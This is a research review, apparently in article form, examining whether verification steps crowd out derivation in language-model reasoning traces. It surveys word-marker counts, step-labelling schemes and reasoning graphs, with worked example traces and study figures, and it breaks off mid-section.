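# Does checking crowd out problem-solving in language models' reasoning traces, and can the text show it?

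## What are checking and deriving, and what would it mean for one to crowd out the other?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It picks each token based on the question and everything it has written so far. It stops when it produces a special end token or reaches its token budget, the maximum amount of text it may write on a problem. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this process formally. Because the model can only add text, it cannot erase an earlier line and can correct it only by writing another.

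A reasoning model is a language model trained to write an extended chain of reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. In some parts of a trace the model works out new results, and in others it goes back over results it has already reached. OpenAI's o1 made this kind of model famous in 2024, but OpenAI kept the traces hidden. Many more researchers began studying traces closely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 with its traces visible.

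*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) describes the usual shape of an R1 trace. The model restates the problem, makes one long pass that ends in an interim answer, reconsiders that answer in a series of mostly shorter passes, and then settles on a final answer. One example is a school problem about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white. R1 gets 3 bolts almost at once, then goes back three more times to what "half that much" refers to and gets 3 each time. Traces from Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, follow much the same pattern, but those from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss follow a very different one.

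### How training produced so much re-examination

DeepSeek's developers never told the model to check its work. They used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on problems whose answers a simple program can mark. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes the procedure for R1-Zero, the preliminary version. The model writes 16 responses to a question. A rule compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward if they match, with a further reward for putting the reasoning between the required tags. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then scores each response against the other 15:

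score = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct, and a correct response earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in correct responses more likely and those in wrong responses less likely. Every token gets its response's score, so a decisive derivation, a useful check and a pointless third check of the same sum are all reinforced equally if they appear in a correct response.

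R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the training run. Its responses grew steadily longer. A count of ten reflective words such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake" rose five- to sevenfold, and "wait" itself, nearly absent early on, spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek-AI took this as a sign that the model had taught itself to reflect. (The developers also doubled the token budget at step 8,200, from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped there. Some of the late change may simply be extra room.)

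Later work weakens this account. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to the base model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote "wait" and "Aha" before any reinforcement learning. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 18 training runs that began from base models that didn't write "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word remained nearly absent in 17 of the runs. Models mostly pick it up from training data that contains reasoning traces, and some reinforcement learning recipes then make it more frequent. The study measured use of the word, and a model can re-examine a step without writing it. Still, the result fits a more general point that Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) make in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, that reinforcement learning can only amplify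 behaviors that already appear in successful responses.

The length of traces also depends on how the training formula handles response length. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, scaled the method to a model with a trillion parameters and saw responses grow even on easy questions that the model already got right on the first attempt, which they call "length inertia". They blame a formula that adds up the training signal over every token, so that long responses count for more, and they report that dividing by response length stopped the growth. They also cut repetitive verification steps out of the traces before the next round of training. Liu and colleagues blame the division itself, because it reduces the penalty per token when a wrong answer is long. The two groups blame opposite settings of the same formula, and which diagnosis applies probably depends on the rest of the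 training setup. On either account, a long trace full of checks is poor evidence that the problem needed them.

### Deriving and checking in a small trace

A derivation is a step that establishes a result not yet in the trace. A check, or verification, is a step that tests a result or candidate answer already in the trace. A candidate answer is a complete answer to the problem that appears in the trace, whether or not the model keeps it. A local check tests an intermediate step before the first candidate answer appears, and a final-answer check comes after a candidate has appeared. A strategy change drops or revises the approach without testing any particular result.

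One example problem is to find the smallest positive n that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5. An invented trace that derives the answer might run as follows.

| Step | Text | Kind of step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | I need the smallest n with remainder 2 on division by 3 and remainder 3 on division by 5. | Restating the problem |
| 2 | The condition on 3 means n = 3a + 2. | Derivation |
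| 3 | That looks awkward. Start from the condition on 5 instead. | Strategy change |
| 4 | n = 5k + 3, with k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. | Derivation |
| 5 | 5k + 3 = 3(k + 1) + 2k, so n and 2k leave the same remainder on division by 3. | Derivation |
| 6 | Check with k = 2: n is 13 and 2k is 4, and both leave remainder 1. Good. | Local check |
| 7 | So 2k must leave remainder 2, which happens when k is 1, 4, 7 and so on. | Derivation |
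| 8 | The smallest is k = 1, which gives n = 8. | Derivation, first candidate answer |
| 9 | Check: 8 = 3 × 2 + 2 and 8 = 5 × 1 + 3. | Final-answer check |
| 10 | The answer is 8. | Stating the answer |

Both checks here are confirmatory, meaning they leave the result unchanged. A corrective check would have replaced a wrong result with a right one. The verification share, the fraction of steps (or tokens) used for checks, is 2 in 10.

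Researchers make roughly the same distinctions under different names. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates a "recheck", which tests something the model has already derived, from a "rethink", which revises the strategy. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) splits each trace at the first candidate answer and calls everything after it reflection. That category includes more than final-answer checks, since a model may also restart the problem after its first answer.

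The same problem yields to trial and error.

| Step | Text | By its form | By its function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | I need the smallest n with remainder 2 on division by 3 and remainder 3 on division by 5. | Restating | Restating |
| 2 | Remainder 3 on division by 5 gives 3, 8, 13 and so on. | Derivation | Derivation |
| 3 | Try 3. | Candidate answer | Search |
| 4 | 3 leaves remainder 0 on division by 3. No. | Check | Search |
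| 5 | Try 8. | Candidate answer | Search |
| 6 | 8 leaves remainder 2 on division by 3. Yes. | Check | Search |
| 7 | Nothing on the list lies between 3 and 8, so 8 is the smallest. | Derivation | Derivation |
| 8 | Wait, let me check 8 again. | Check | Check |
| 9 | 8 = 3 × 2 + 2 and 8 = 5 × 1 + 3. | Check | Check |
| 10 | The answer is 8. | Stating the answer | Stating the answer |

Steps 4 and 6 are hard to classify, and much of the evidence depends on how such steps are classified. Each tests a number already on the page against a condition, which is what a check does. But this testing is also how the trace solves the problem. The trace did not contain the fact that 8 works until step 6, so step 6 also meets the definition of a derivation. The solution would stand without steps 8 and 9, but not without steps 4 and 6.

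So the verification share of this trace is 4 in 10 if tests of new candidates count as checks, twice the share in the deriving trace. If those tests count as search, the share is 2 in 10, the same as in the deriving trace.

Published definitions do not remove the problem. Long and colleagues count "candidate testing" as a kind of recheck. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), which describes a reasoning model of that name, prints the instructions for the language model that sorted its steps. They say that in verification the model is "testing, not producing", which covers steps 4 and 6. But another rule moves any step whose conclusion already appears earlier in the trace into a category called "other", and steps 8 and 9 would go there. The result is again 2 in 10, but with steps 4 and 6 counted instead of 8 and 9. The scheme of Kang and colleagues has a similar problem. If their extraction program accepted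 the 3 as a candidate, the move from 3 to 8 would count as a corrective reflection, although the model never concluded that 3 was correct.

A model may check its work without putting the check into words. Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model, on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to hit a target. Partway through training, the model wrote out its checks, for instance that a product was too high. Later it ran through one attempt after another until it hit the target, with no words of evaluation. It presumably still compared its attempts with the target, but a reader would find far fewer checks in the text.

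### Four things "crowding out" can mean

The plainest meaning concerns shares: checks fill most of the trace. To test this, someone labels the steps and counts. A verification share above one half, over many traces, supports the claim for that model and that kind of task, and a lower share refutes it. (In eight reasoning models, Kang and colleagues found 17% to 48% of tokens after the first candidate answer, not all of them checks.)

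A stronger claim is that checks use up tokens that derivation needed. For this to be true of a trace, the model must have failed to solve the problem, run short of tokens, and been able to finish if it had used the checking tokens to derive. A trace that breaks off in the middle of a calculation suggests this, but the real test is to suppress the checks, with the problems and token budget held fixed, and see whether the model solves more. If it does, the result supports the claim. If accuracy stays level while traces get shorter, the checks were wasteful, which is a different finding because the model still had the tokens it needed. And if the model ends its failed traces with most of the budget unused, tokens were not scarce.

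Crowding out can also mean a mismatch of method, where the model tests candidates on a task that calls for derivation. Trying numbers works on the remainder problem above, but it fails if the conditions become remainder 2 on division by 6 and remainder 3 on division by 4. A model could try 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on until its budget ran out and learn only that each one fails. A one-line argument shows that no such n exists, because the first condition requires an even number and the second an odd one. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, 2026) uses logic formulas with the same asymmetry, where one working assignment is enough to show that a formula has a solution, but showing that it has none takes an argument covering every case. The mismatch claim gains support if models keep proposing candidates on problems that have no solution, get them wrong, and do better when told to argue by cases.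 It loses support if they fail just as often when they do derive.

The last claim is that rewarding a model for checking, or training it on traces full of checks, makes it a weaker solver. No single trace can provide evidence for or against this. Testing it requires two copies of one base model, trained on the same problems with the same amount of computing, where only one learns to check heavily. The claim holds if the heavy checker reaches fewer correct first candidates or solves fewer problems when it isn't allowed to check, and fails if it does as well or better. Comparing two finished models that happen to differ in how much they check gives only weak evidence, because they will differ in many other ways.

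A high verification share establishes none of the other three. Appending thirty more repetitions of step 9 to the deriving trace would make checks 32 of its 40 steps, or 80%, without changing the derivation or the answer. Checking can also prevent a model from solving a problem when the share is low. If a model has 1,000 tokens, spends 100 on a needless local check, and runs out 50 tokens short of the answer, its verification share is only 10%, but it would have finished without the check. The share also doesn't show whether the task called for candidates or for an argument, or what the model could have done after different training. Finding that traces with more checks fail more often doesn't help much either, because a hard problem can cause both the checking and the failure.

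### What the order of a trace rules out

A check after the first candidate answer cannot have displaced the derivation of that answer, because the model had already written it. Deleting step 9 from the deriving trace would not change steps 1 to 8. A final-answer check can displace a second attempt at the problem, but losing that attempt lowers accuracy only if the first candidate was wrong and the second attempt would have corrected it. If the first candidate was right, further checking uses tokens and may lead the model to abandon a correct answer, but it does not displace the solving.

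A longer R1 trace from Marjanović and colleagues, on how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them want to sit together, contains both second attempts and repetition. R1 first treats the three as a block and gets 720, which is correct. It then tries fixing one person's seat and gets 240. In its thirteenth cycle it returns to 240, and in its twentieth it tries another arrangement and gets 480. Marjanović and colleagues call the long, fresh attempts "re-blooms" and the short returns to old ground "rumination", and they report that rumination obstructs further exploration. In this report's terms, they claim that going over old results displaces second attempts, but they make no such claim about the first derivation.

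By contrast, the local check in step 6 of the deriving trace comes before any candidate and uses tokens that steps 7 and 8 still need. If checking ever leaves too few tokens for a first derivation, it does so through such checks of intermediate results, in traces that run out of tokens before any candidate appears.

The argument from order is weaker when the first candidate is little more than a guess. In the trying trace, the candidate 3 appears at step 3 after almost no derivation, and all the work that solves the problem comes later. The argument then covers almost none of the problem-solving, and a measure that splits the trace at the first candidate counts the whole search as reflection. The order within a trace also doesn't limit what can change during training. A model that has learned to check at length after answering may also have learned to answer sooner, after less derivation.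 This damage wouldn't be visible in individual traces. It could be detected only by comparing the model's first candidates with those of a copy trained without the habit, which would be more accurate.

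## Can counting words tell checking from deriving?

The easiest way to find checks in a trace is to search for words that tend to accompany them. A researcher lists lexical markers, such as "wait" or "let me check", counts how often they appear, and usually sets a threshold for a high count. A program can do this for millions of traces without anyone reading them. Whether the result measures checking depends on the list and the counting rule, and both vary a great deal.

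Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, estimated how often 21 models check their work without being asked by counting a response as self-verifying if it contained any of 17 phrases. This was true of 96% of responses from Qwen3 models and 73% from smaller models trained on R1's traces, but only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which are not reasoning models. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ReflCtrl*, searched for four phrases in each paragraph of a trace separately. Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, counted two words in English and five in Chinese to "roughly illustrate" how often models reflect.

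| Source | Markers | Counting rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lu and colleagues | Pauses: hold on, wait. Announcements: double-check, or "let me" followed by verify, check, recalculate or any word in re-. Returns: reconsider, going back. Admissions: mistake, or "I" followed by forgot, missed or made. Rejections: this is wrong, that's not, that's wrong, that doesn't | One hit marks the whole response |
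| Yan and colleagues | wait, let me check, double-check, alternatively | One hit marks the paragraph |
| Dang and colleagues | Wait, But; 不过 (however), 或者 (or), 等等 (wait), 但是 (but), 不对 (that's not right) | Total hits in the response |
| Kou and colleagues | wait, in any spelling | Hits per 1,000 tokens; below 0.05 the word is near absent |

Some of these phrases have little to do with checking. "That's not" also matches "that's not needed here", and "alternatively" usually introduces a change of strategy. The Chinese list includes a word for "or", which the English list lacks, and 等等 ("wait") can also mean "and so on", so counts in the two languages are not directly comparable.

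Most researchers write their lists of words to count by hand, but *TrigReason* (2026) describes a list drawn from data. A larger model picked out hesitant steps in 960 traces from two small reasoning models, a program found the most frequent phrases, and the researchers kept those that consistently conveyed hesitation. For some models, a longer list adds few matches. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that "wait" alone made up about 97% of the matches in DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

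### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a word list picks out checks. Precision is the fraction of flagged steps that are checks, and recall is the fraction of checks that the list flags. The two invented traces for the remainder problem provide a small test of the list "wait", "check" and "instead", which flags any step that contains one of those words.

| | Deriving trace | Trying trace, labeled by function | Trying trace, labeled by form |
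| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real checks | Steps 6, 9 | Steps 8, 9 | Steps 4, 6, 8, 9 |
| Flagged steps | Steps 3, 6, 9 | Step 8 | Step 8 |
| Precision | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Recall | 2 of 2 (100%) | 1 of 2 (50%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

The false hit is step 3 of the deriving trace, "Start from the condition on 5 instead", which is a strategy change. In the trying trace, the list misses step 9, a bare line of arithmetic, and steps 4 and 6, which end in a plain "No" and "Yes". The deriving trace has three times as much checking as the trying trace by the count, but either the same amount or half as much by the real labels.

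The published lists do no better. Neither the 17-phrase list nor the four-phrase list would flag anything in the deriving trace, because its checks begin with "Check" rather than "let me check". Both lists would flag step 8 of the trying trace. Lu and colleagues' rule would therefore find self-verification only in the trying trace.

Yan and colleagues tested their own list on 1,000 real traces. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on R1's output, wrote the traces for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A second model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether a stretch of reflection began at each of 28,413 steps.

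| | Judge: reflection begins here | Judge: it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List flags the step | 2,899 | 1,577 |
| List does not flag it | 2,018 | 21,919 |

The list's precision was 64.8% and its recall 59.0%. The list and the judge agreed on 87.3% of steps, but a rule that never flagged anything would have agreed with the judge on 82.7%. The precision figure is a little low because a second "wait" within the same stretch of reflection counted as a false hit. The judge also counted turning to an alternative path as reflection, so the test does not show how well the list isolates checks.

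The word list and the judge agree much more closely on the total than on individual steps. The list flagged 4,476 steps and the judge flagged 4,917, a difference of 9%, because the list's false hits and misses largely cancel. A count can therefore be about right for a whole set of traces but unreliable for any one step. The errors may not cancel for another model or another kind of problem.

### Where the errors come from

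One trace that Yan and colleagues print contains both kinds of error. In the problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. Partway through, the model writes "Wait, so she uses 3 eggs in the morning" and then adds 3 and 4. The 7 is a new result, so this "wait" opens a derivation. After reaching $18, the model writes "Wait, let me double-check my steps", which does open a check. It then redoes the whole calculation with letters for the quantities, "just to visualize it", and gets $18 again. That last pass contains none of the four phrases, although it retests the answer more thoroughly than the marked check did.

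Other studies confirm that the common markers have several uses. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked inside a model for features that make "wait" more or less likely, and linked them to starting over, recalling knowledge and expressing uncertainty, as well as to double-checking. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) lists "let me" as an opening for recalling a fact and for doing or checking a calculation. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) treats "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm" as signs of a transition, which may lead to a check or to a different approach.

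A word's position helps somewhat in telling checking from deriving. *Oops, Wait* (2026) divides the uses of "wait" at the point where the probability of the answer jumps. Before the jump, the word typically extends or reconsiders the reasoning, and after it, the word typically introduces a double-check or a summary. But because the division uses only position, it would group a check of an intermediate result before the jump with new ideas.

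A stricter list produces fewer false hits but more misses. Liu and colleagues deliberately kept their list small, and still found false hits and reflection that used none of their words. They also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the responses, but it misjudged some of the long and complicated ones. No word list could have found the silent checks in the Countdown traces of Gandhi and colleagues.

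Models also differ in vocabulary. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Kou and colleagues counted 4.42 uses of "wait" per thousand tokens in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, and 1.56 in Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B used "wait" only 0.2 times per thousand tokens, but opened sentences with "but" 98 times per thousand and with "perhaps" 28 times. A researcher counting "wait" would conclude that this model hardly ever reconsiders, while one using the English list of Dang and colleagues, which includes "But", would probably conclude that it reconsiders almost constantly.

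The same model can also use a word at very different rates depending on the task and the prompt. Kou and colleagues measured a version of OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, after reinforcement learning. It wrote "wait" 17.1 times per thousand tokens on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and 0.22 times on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test for which the prompt included worked examples. It seems unlikely that the model checked its work about eighty times as often per token on GSM8K.

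Training can also change what a marker indicates. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 pairs of half-finished solutions that differed only in one planted arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait", "hmm" or a similar word followed within two sentences. With reinforcement learning, these words distinguished the faulty solutions from the sound ones more reliably, but the model also became more likely to write them in general. A rising count during training therefore reflects both better error detection and a greater tendency to use the words. The model also shifted from "Wait," at the start of a sentence toward "wait, wait" in the middle of one, which a case-sensitive search for "Wait" would miss.

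Finally, a longer text contains more reflection words even if their density stays the same. Dang and colleagues found that reflection words and total length rose together when a model's instant guess disagreed with its reasoned answer. Length affects the any-hit rule most. Suppose a model writes a marker once every 2,000 tokens on average, at random points. A 500-token answer then has a 22% chance of containing one, and an 8,000-token trace has a 98% chance. Length alone could produce part of the gap that Lu and colleagues found between Qwen3 and Llama 3.

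Dividing the count by trace length corrects for longer traces, but not for harder questions. In the GSM8K traces of Yan and colleagues, 25.8% of steps on easy questions and 37.5% on hard ones matched the four-phrase list. A model given harder questions will appear to check more on any of these measures.

### Switch words and abandoned ideas

Researchers also use markers such as "alternatively" to detect another fault, dropping a line of reasoning that could still have worked. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested these switch words on Qwen3-8B with three kinds of puzzle: ZebraLogic, where the model works out who lives in which house; the 24 Game, where it has to make 24 from four numbers; and PlanBench, where it plans a sequence of actions such as stacking blocks. Its program rebuilds each trace as a tree of results and branches, and works out whether a correct solution is still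 reachable from each branch.

Half of the steps with a switch word left a branch that could not lead to a correct solution (58% on ZebraLogic, 47% on the 24 Game and 51% on PlanBench). Leaving such a branch is the right move, so a penalty on switch words would discourage good decisions about as often as bad ones. In one ZebraLogic trace, a switch word appears both where the model leaves a case that could still work and where it leaves a case it has just refuted, so the words don't help tell the two apart.

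The program could rule out these branches because it had access to the solution. The model may not have known they were dead, and it may have left some of them by luck. Leaving a dead branch is not premature abandonment, but it does not always show sound judgment.

Four language-model researchers then reviewed a sample by hand. They confirmed premature abandonment in 12 of the 44 switch-word steps they could judge (27%) and in 14 of 44 steps that ARBOR had flagged (32%). Of the 21 confirmed cases in the pooled sample, switch words had caught 62% and ARBOR 71%. The review supports the criticism of switch words, but ARBOR was only slightly better at detecting premature abandonment.

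### SELFDOUBT: weighing doubt against checking

A word count might predict whether an answer is right even if it can't identify individual checks. In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) try this by comparing how often words of doubt, such as "maybe", and words of checking, such as "verify", appear in a trace.

1. They ask four language models, five times each, for 50 single words that people use when uncertain. They make a separate request for 50 words that people use when actively testing an answer they have already given.
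2. They keep a word if it appears in at least three of a model's five lists, for at least three of the four models. This leaves 41 hedging words and 48 checking words.
3. An embedding model turns each word into a vector, so that words with similar meanings point in similar directions. A program averages the vectors in each set and drops words too far from the average (a cosine similarity below 0.7), for up to six rounds. All 41 hedging words and 46 checking words survive. "Plugging" is among the words that go, although plugging a number back into an equation is a standard check. The ten words closest to each average become the seeds.
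4. For each reasoning model they want to score, they collect 90 of its traces and extract phrases of one to three words that occur in at least nine of them. Each phrase g gets a score: Δ(g) = cos(g, average of checking seeds) − cos(g, average of hedging seeds). Phrases with a high enough score join that model's checking list, those with a low enough score join its hedging list, and the program discards the rest.

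Unlike a fixed list, this procedure adapts to each model's vocabulary. It still involves judgment, because Pandey and colleagues chose separate cutoffs for each model by inspecting how the scores were distributed.

With h hedging hits and v checking hits in a trace, the hedge-to-verify ratio is

HVR = h / (v + 1)

A trace with 6 hedges and 2 checking words scores 6/3 = 2, and one with 6 hedges and no checking words scores 6. A higher score is supposed to mean a less reliable answer. A trace without hedges scores 0 however many checking words it contains. Both invented traces for the remainder problem would score 0 on the seed words.

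Pandey and colleagues tested the ratio on seven models. They had full traces from four (two Qwen3 and two gpt-oss models) and only summaries of the reasoning from the other three (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash). The questions came from BBH, which covers varied reasoning tasks; GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science; and MMLU-Pro. They mainly measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

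| Method | Mean AUROC over 21 model–task pairs |
| --- | --- |
| Ratio plus the model's stated confidence (the SELFDOUBT score) | 0.790 |
| Trace length plus stated confidence | 0.775 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio alone | 0.751 |
| Stated confidence alone | 0.745 |
| Semantic entropy (how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning) | 0.741 |
| Trace length alone | 0.696 |

The ratio does about as well as asking the model how sure it is or sampling ten answers, which takes roughly ten times as much compute. Combining the ratio with stated confidence helps, but this does not significantly beat combining trace length with stated confidence. The ratio is also fragile, as its AUROC varies over a range of 12.6 points when the cutoffs in step 4 are scaled between half and one and a half times their chosen values.

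Of the 5,455 traces, 1,384 contained no hedging, and 96.1% of their answers were correct, compared with about 80% overall. Pandey and colleagues reviewed the 54 wrong answers and judged only 8 to be real errors, attributing the rest to faulty answer keys and ambiguous questions. They did not review the answers marked correct, so the review could only raise the 96.1% figure. The share of traces without hedging depended heavily on the model. It was 53% for Claude but only 4% for Qwen3 4B. Gemini had just seven such traces, four of which had correct answers.

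Checking words don't affect that result, because the ratio is 0 whenever a trace has no hedges. Among traces with at least one hedge, the ratio's AUROC falls to 0.698, below the 0.718 for stated confidence. Pandey and colleagues don't compare the ratio with a plain count of hedges, so their experiments don't show whether including checking words improves on counting hedges alone. Much of the signal may come from models hedging less on easy questions.

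The ratio also improves when a trace uses the wording of a check, whether or not any checking follows. Adding "let me verify" twice to the trace with 6 hedges and 2 checking words would lower its score from 2 to 1.2. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but did not test how much it matters.

### What a count can support

Word counts are most useful for comparing runs of the same model. If two runs use the same model, problems and prompt and differ in only one setting, the word list will probably miss a similar fraction of checks in both, so a large fall in the count is reasonable evidence of less re-examination. Comparisons across training are weaker, given how OLMo-3's use of "wait" changed, and comparisons between different models are weaker still.

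Counts also work as a quick first screen for choosing which traces to read closely or which answers need a second opinion. They can be accurate enough for estimating averages, too. Yan and colleagues used their flagged steps to estimate the direction in which a model's internal activity differs between reflection and other reasoning. When they repeated the estimate with the judge's labels, they got a similar direction, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.81 between the two.

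Counting markers cannot give the verification share, because a marker shows at best where a check begins, not how long it lasts. QwQ-32B writes "wait" 4.42 times per thousand tokens. If each one opened a 20-token check, checks would fill about 9% of the trace. If each opened a 150-token check, they would fill about 66%. The first figure would refute the claim that checks take up most of the text, and the second would support it.

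## Can labelled steps and reasoning graphs tell them apart?

If every step of a trace has a label, such as "derive" or "check", a researcher can add up the tokens under each label and get the verification share directly. The accuracy of the result depends on the rules for borderline steps and on the person or model that applies them. Some methods judge each step by itself, some also record how steps relate to one another, and the most detailed track what the trace has established so far.

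### Labels for single steps

One set of labels comes from Alan Schoenfeld, who studies how people learn mathematics. In 1985, drawing on hundreds of hours of recordings of students thinking aloud over unfamiliar problems, he divided their work into six kinds of episode: reading, analyzing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, first applied these labels to reasoning traces. They labeled 3,087 sentences from 38 of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to mathematics questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. They also used "monitor", a later addition to Schoenfeld's scheme, for remarks such as "But wait, hold on."

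*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 15 models and 100 olympiad-level problems, and added an eighth label for stating an answer. Its guidebook settles many of the borderline cases.

| Label | What it covers | Borderline rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read | Restating the question | "Wait, the problem says..." belongs here, because it has content |
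| Analyze | Inference without concrete calculation | Substituting a value makes it Implement |
| Plan | Announcing the next step | "Let's double-check" is Verify |
| Implement | Calculating, listing cases | A conclusion that follows a calculation stays here |
| Explore | Guesses and tentative ideas | Only the "maybe we can try" sentence counts, not the calculation after it |
| Verify | Judging a result or a method | Can include recalculating by another method |
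| Monitor | Short remarks such as "Hmm" | A remark with specific content goes elsewhere |
| Answer | Answering the problem as a whole | Includes provisional answers |

These rules separate "wait" as a pause from "wait" as the start of a check, which a word list cannot do. They work less well on long checks. After "Let me double-check", a model may spend ten sentences recalculating, and each of them looks like Implement when read alone. Li, Zhang and colleagues therefore also labeled whole paragraphs as General, Explore or Verify, so a calculation inside a check could carry both an Implement and a Verify label. Li, Fan and colleagues dropped the paragraph labels to simplify large comparisons, so their verification shares may leave out some of the recalculation in checks.

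Both groups tested language models as labelers against human labels. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the olympiad set, GPT-5 agreed with the human label on 86.3% of sentences. Random labels with the same frequencies would agree on about 20%, so kappa is (0.863 − 0.20) / 0.80, or about 0.83. On a test portion of their SAT set, Li, Zhang and colleagues report 80.5% accuracy and a kappa of 0.76 for GPT-4.1. Accuracy with the same kind of prompt was only 68.1% on their full set, so the 80.5% may be too optimistic.

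Overall agreement is a poor guide to how well a model counts checks. For that, the useful measures are precision and recall on the Verify label alone, or their harmonic mean, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both are high. Both groups print tables of which labels the models confused, and these yield the following figures.

| Labeler and human-labeled set | Overall accuracy | Verify share, by people | Verify share, by model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
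| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, SAT questions | 80.5% | 20.3% | 28.4% | 65% | 91% | 0.76 |
| GPT-4.1, olympiad problems | 86.1% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 91% | 68% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5, olympiad problems | 86.3% | 14.7% | 16.0% | 80% | 87% | 0.83 |

(The olympiad set contains 7,067 sentences according to the paper's text, but the entries in its table add up to 7,799, and that total reproduces the reported accuracy.)

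GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 label the olympiad traces with almost equal accuracy, but GPT-5 finds 46% more checks. GPT-4.1 overcounts checks by 40% on the SAT questions and undercounts them by about a quarter on the olympiad problems, which used a different guidebook and different traces. Labeling alone could account for a difference of a few percentage points between two studies' verification shares.

*Apriel-Reasoner* uses a different set of labels. GPT-5.4 cuts each trace into steps and sorts them into eight types: problem setup, forward reasoning, verification, backtracking, subgoal setting, backward chaining, final answer and "other". Forward reasoning moves from known information toward the solution, by calculation or deduction. Verification checks an already computed result against a known condition. If the check fails and the model changes course, the check counts as verification and the change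 of course counts as backtracking. A step that does several things gets the label of the dominant one.

The rule that moves already established results to "other" greatly affects the totals. On AIME 2025, reinforcement learning raised the share of steps labelled verification from 5.3% to 8.1%, while "other" fell from 21.4% to 14.2%. "Other" includes repeated checks as well as filler and repeated answers, and the two categories combined fell from 26.7% to 22.3%. Whether the model checked more or less after training depends on how much of "other" was checking, which the labels don't record.

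The rule also affects confirmatory checks more than corrective ones. A labeler can easily move a confirmatory check to "other" because its result is already in the trace, whereas a corrective check ends in a new result and keeps its label. Estimates based on these labels would therefore probably overstate how often checks correct errors. *Apriel-Reasoner* also gives no figure for agreement between its labeler and people.

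### Graphs of how steps relate

The step "8 = 3 × 2 + 2" can test a result or produce one, depending on what came before it. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) records this by turning each trace into a graph, with steps as nodes and labeled arrows (edges) from earlier steps to later ones. It splits a sentence when its parts do different jobs, so "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" becomes a reasoning step and a planning step.

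The eight node types are planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example, reflection and conclusion. The 14 edge types fall into four groups.

| Group | Edge types | What the edges record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason | infer, execute, restate, elaborate-fact, exemplify | Which premises, plans or facts a step builds on |
| Plan | proceed, verify, decompose, backtrack | What led to a plan |
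| Reflect | positive, negative, uncertain | The attitude a remark expresses toward an earlier step |
| Validate | support, attack | Whether a later step agrees with an earlier one |

Three of these edge types mark checks. A "verify" edge runs from a result to the plan to check it. A "support" edge runs from a result to a later step that reaches the same result independently. An "attack" edge runs from a result to a step that contradicts or corrects it. Copying an earlier line produces only a "restate" edge. The graph can distinguish checks from repetition, and checks that confirm a result from those that correct it.

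Lee and colleagues use these edges to count what they call local verification, and they find about 19 instances per trace. They use the term for a check in the middle of the reasoning, but their search pattern does not test whether an answer has already appeared, and it even accepts a conclusion as the thing the model checks. Their counts are therefore not counts of local checks as defined earlier, which must come before the first candidate answer.

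To see whether people could apply the scheme, four of its developers labeled 31 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ-32B, with two people on each trace. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

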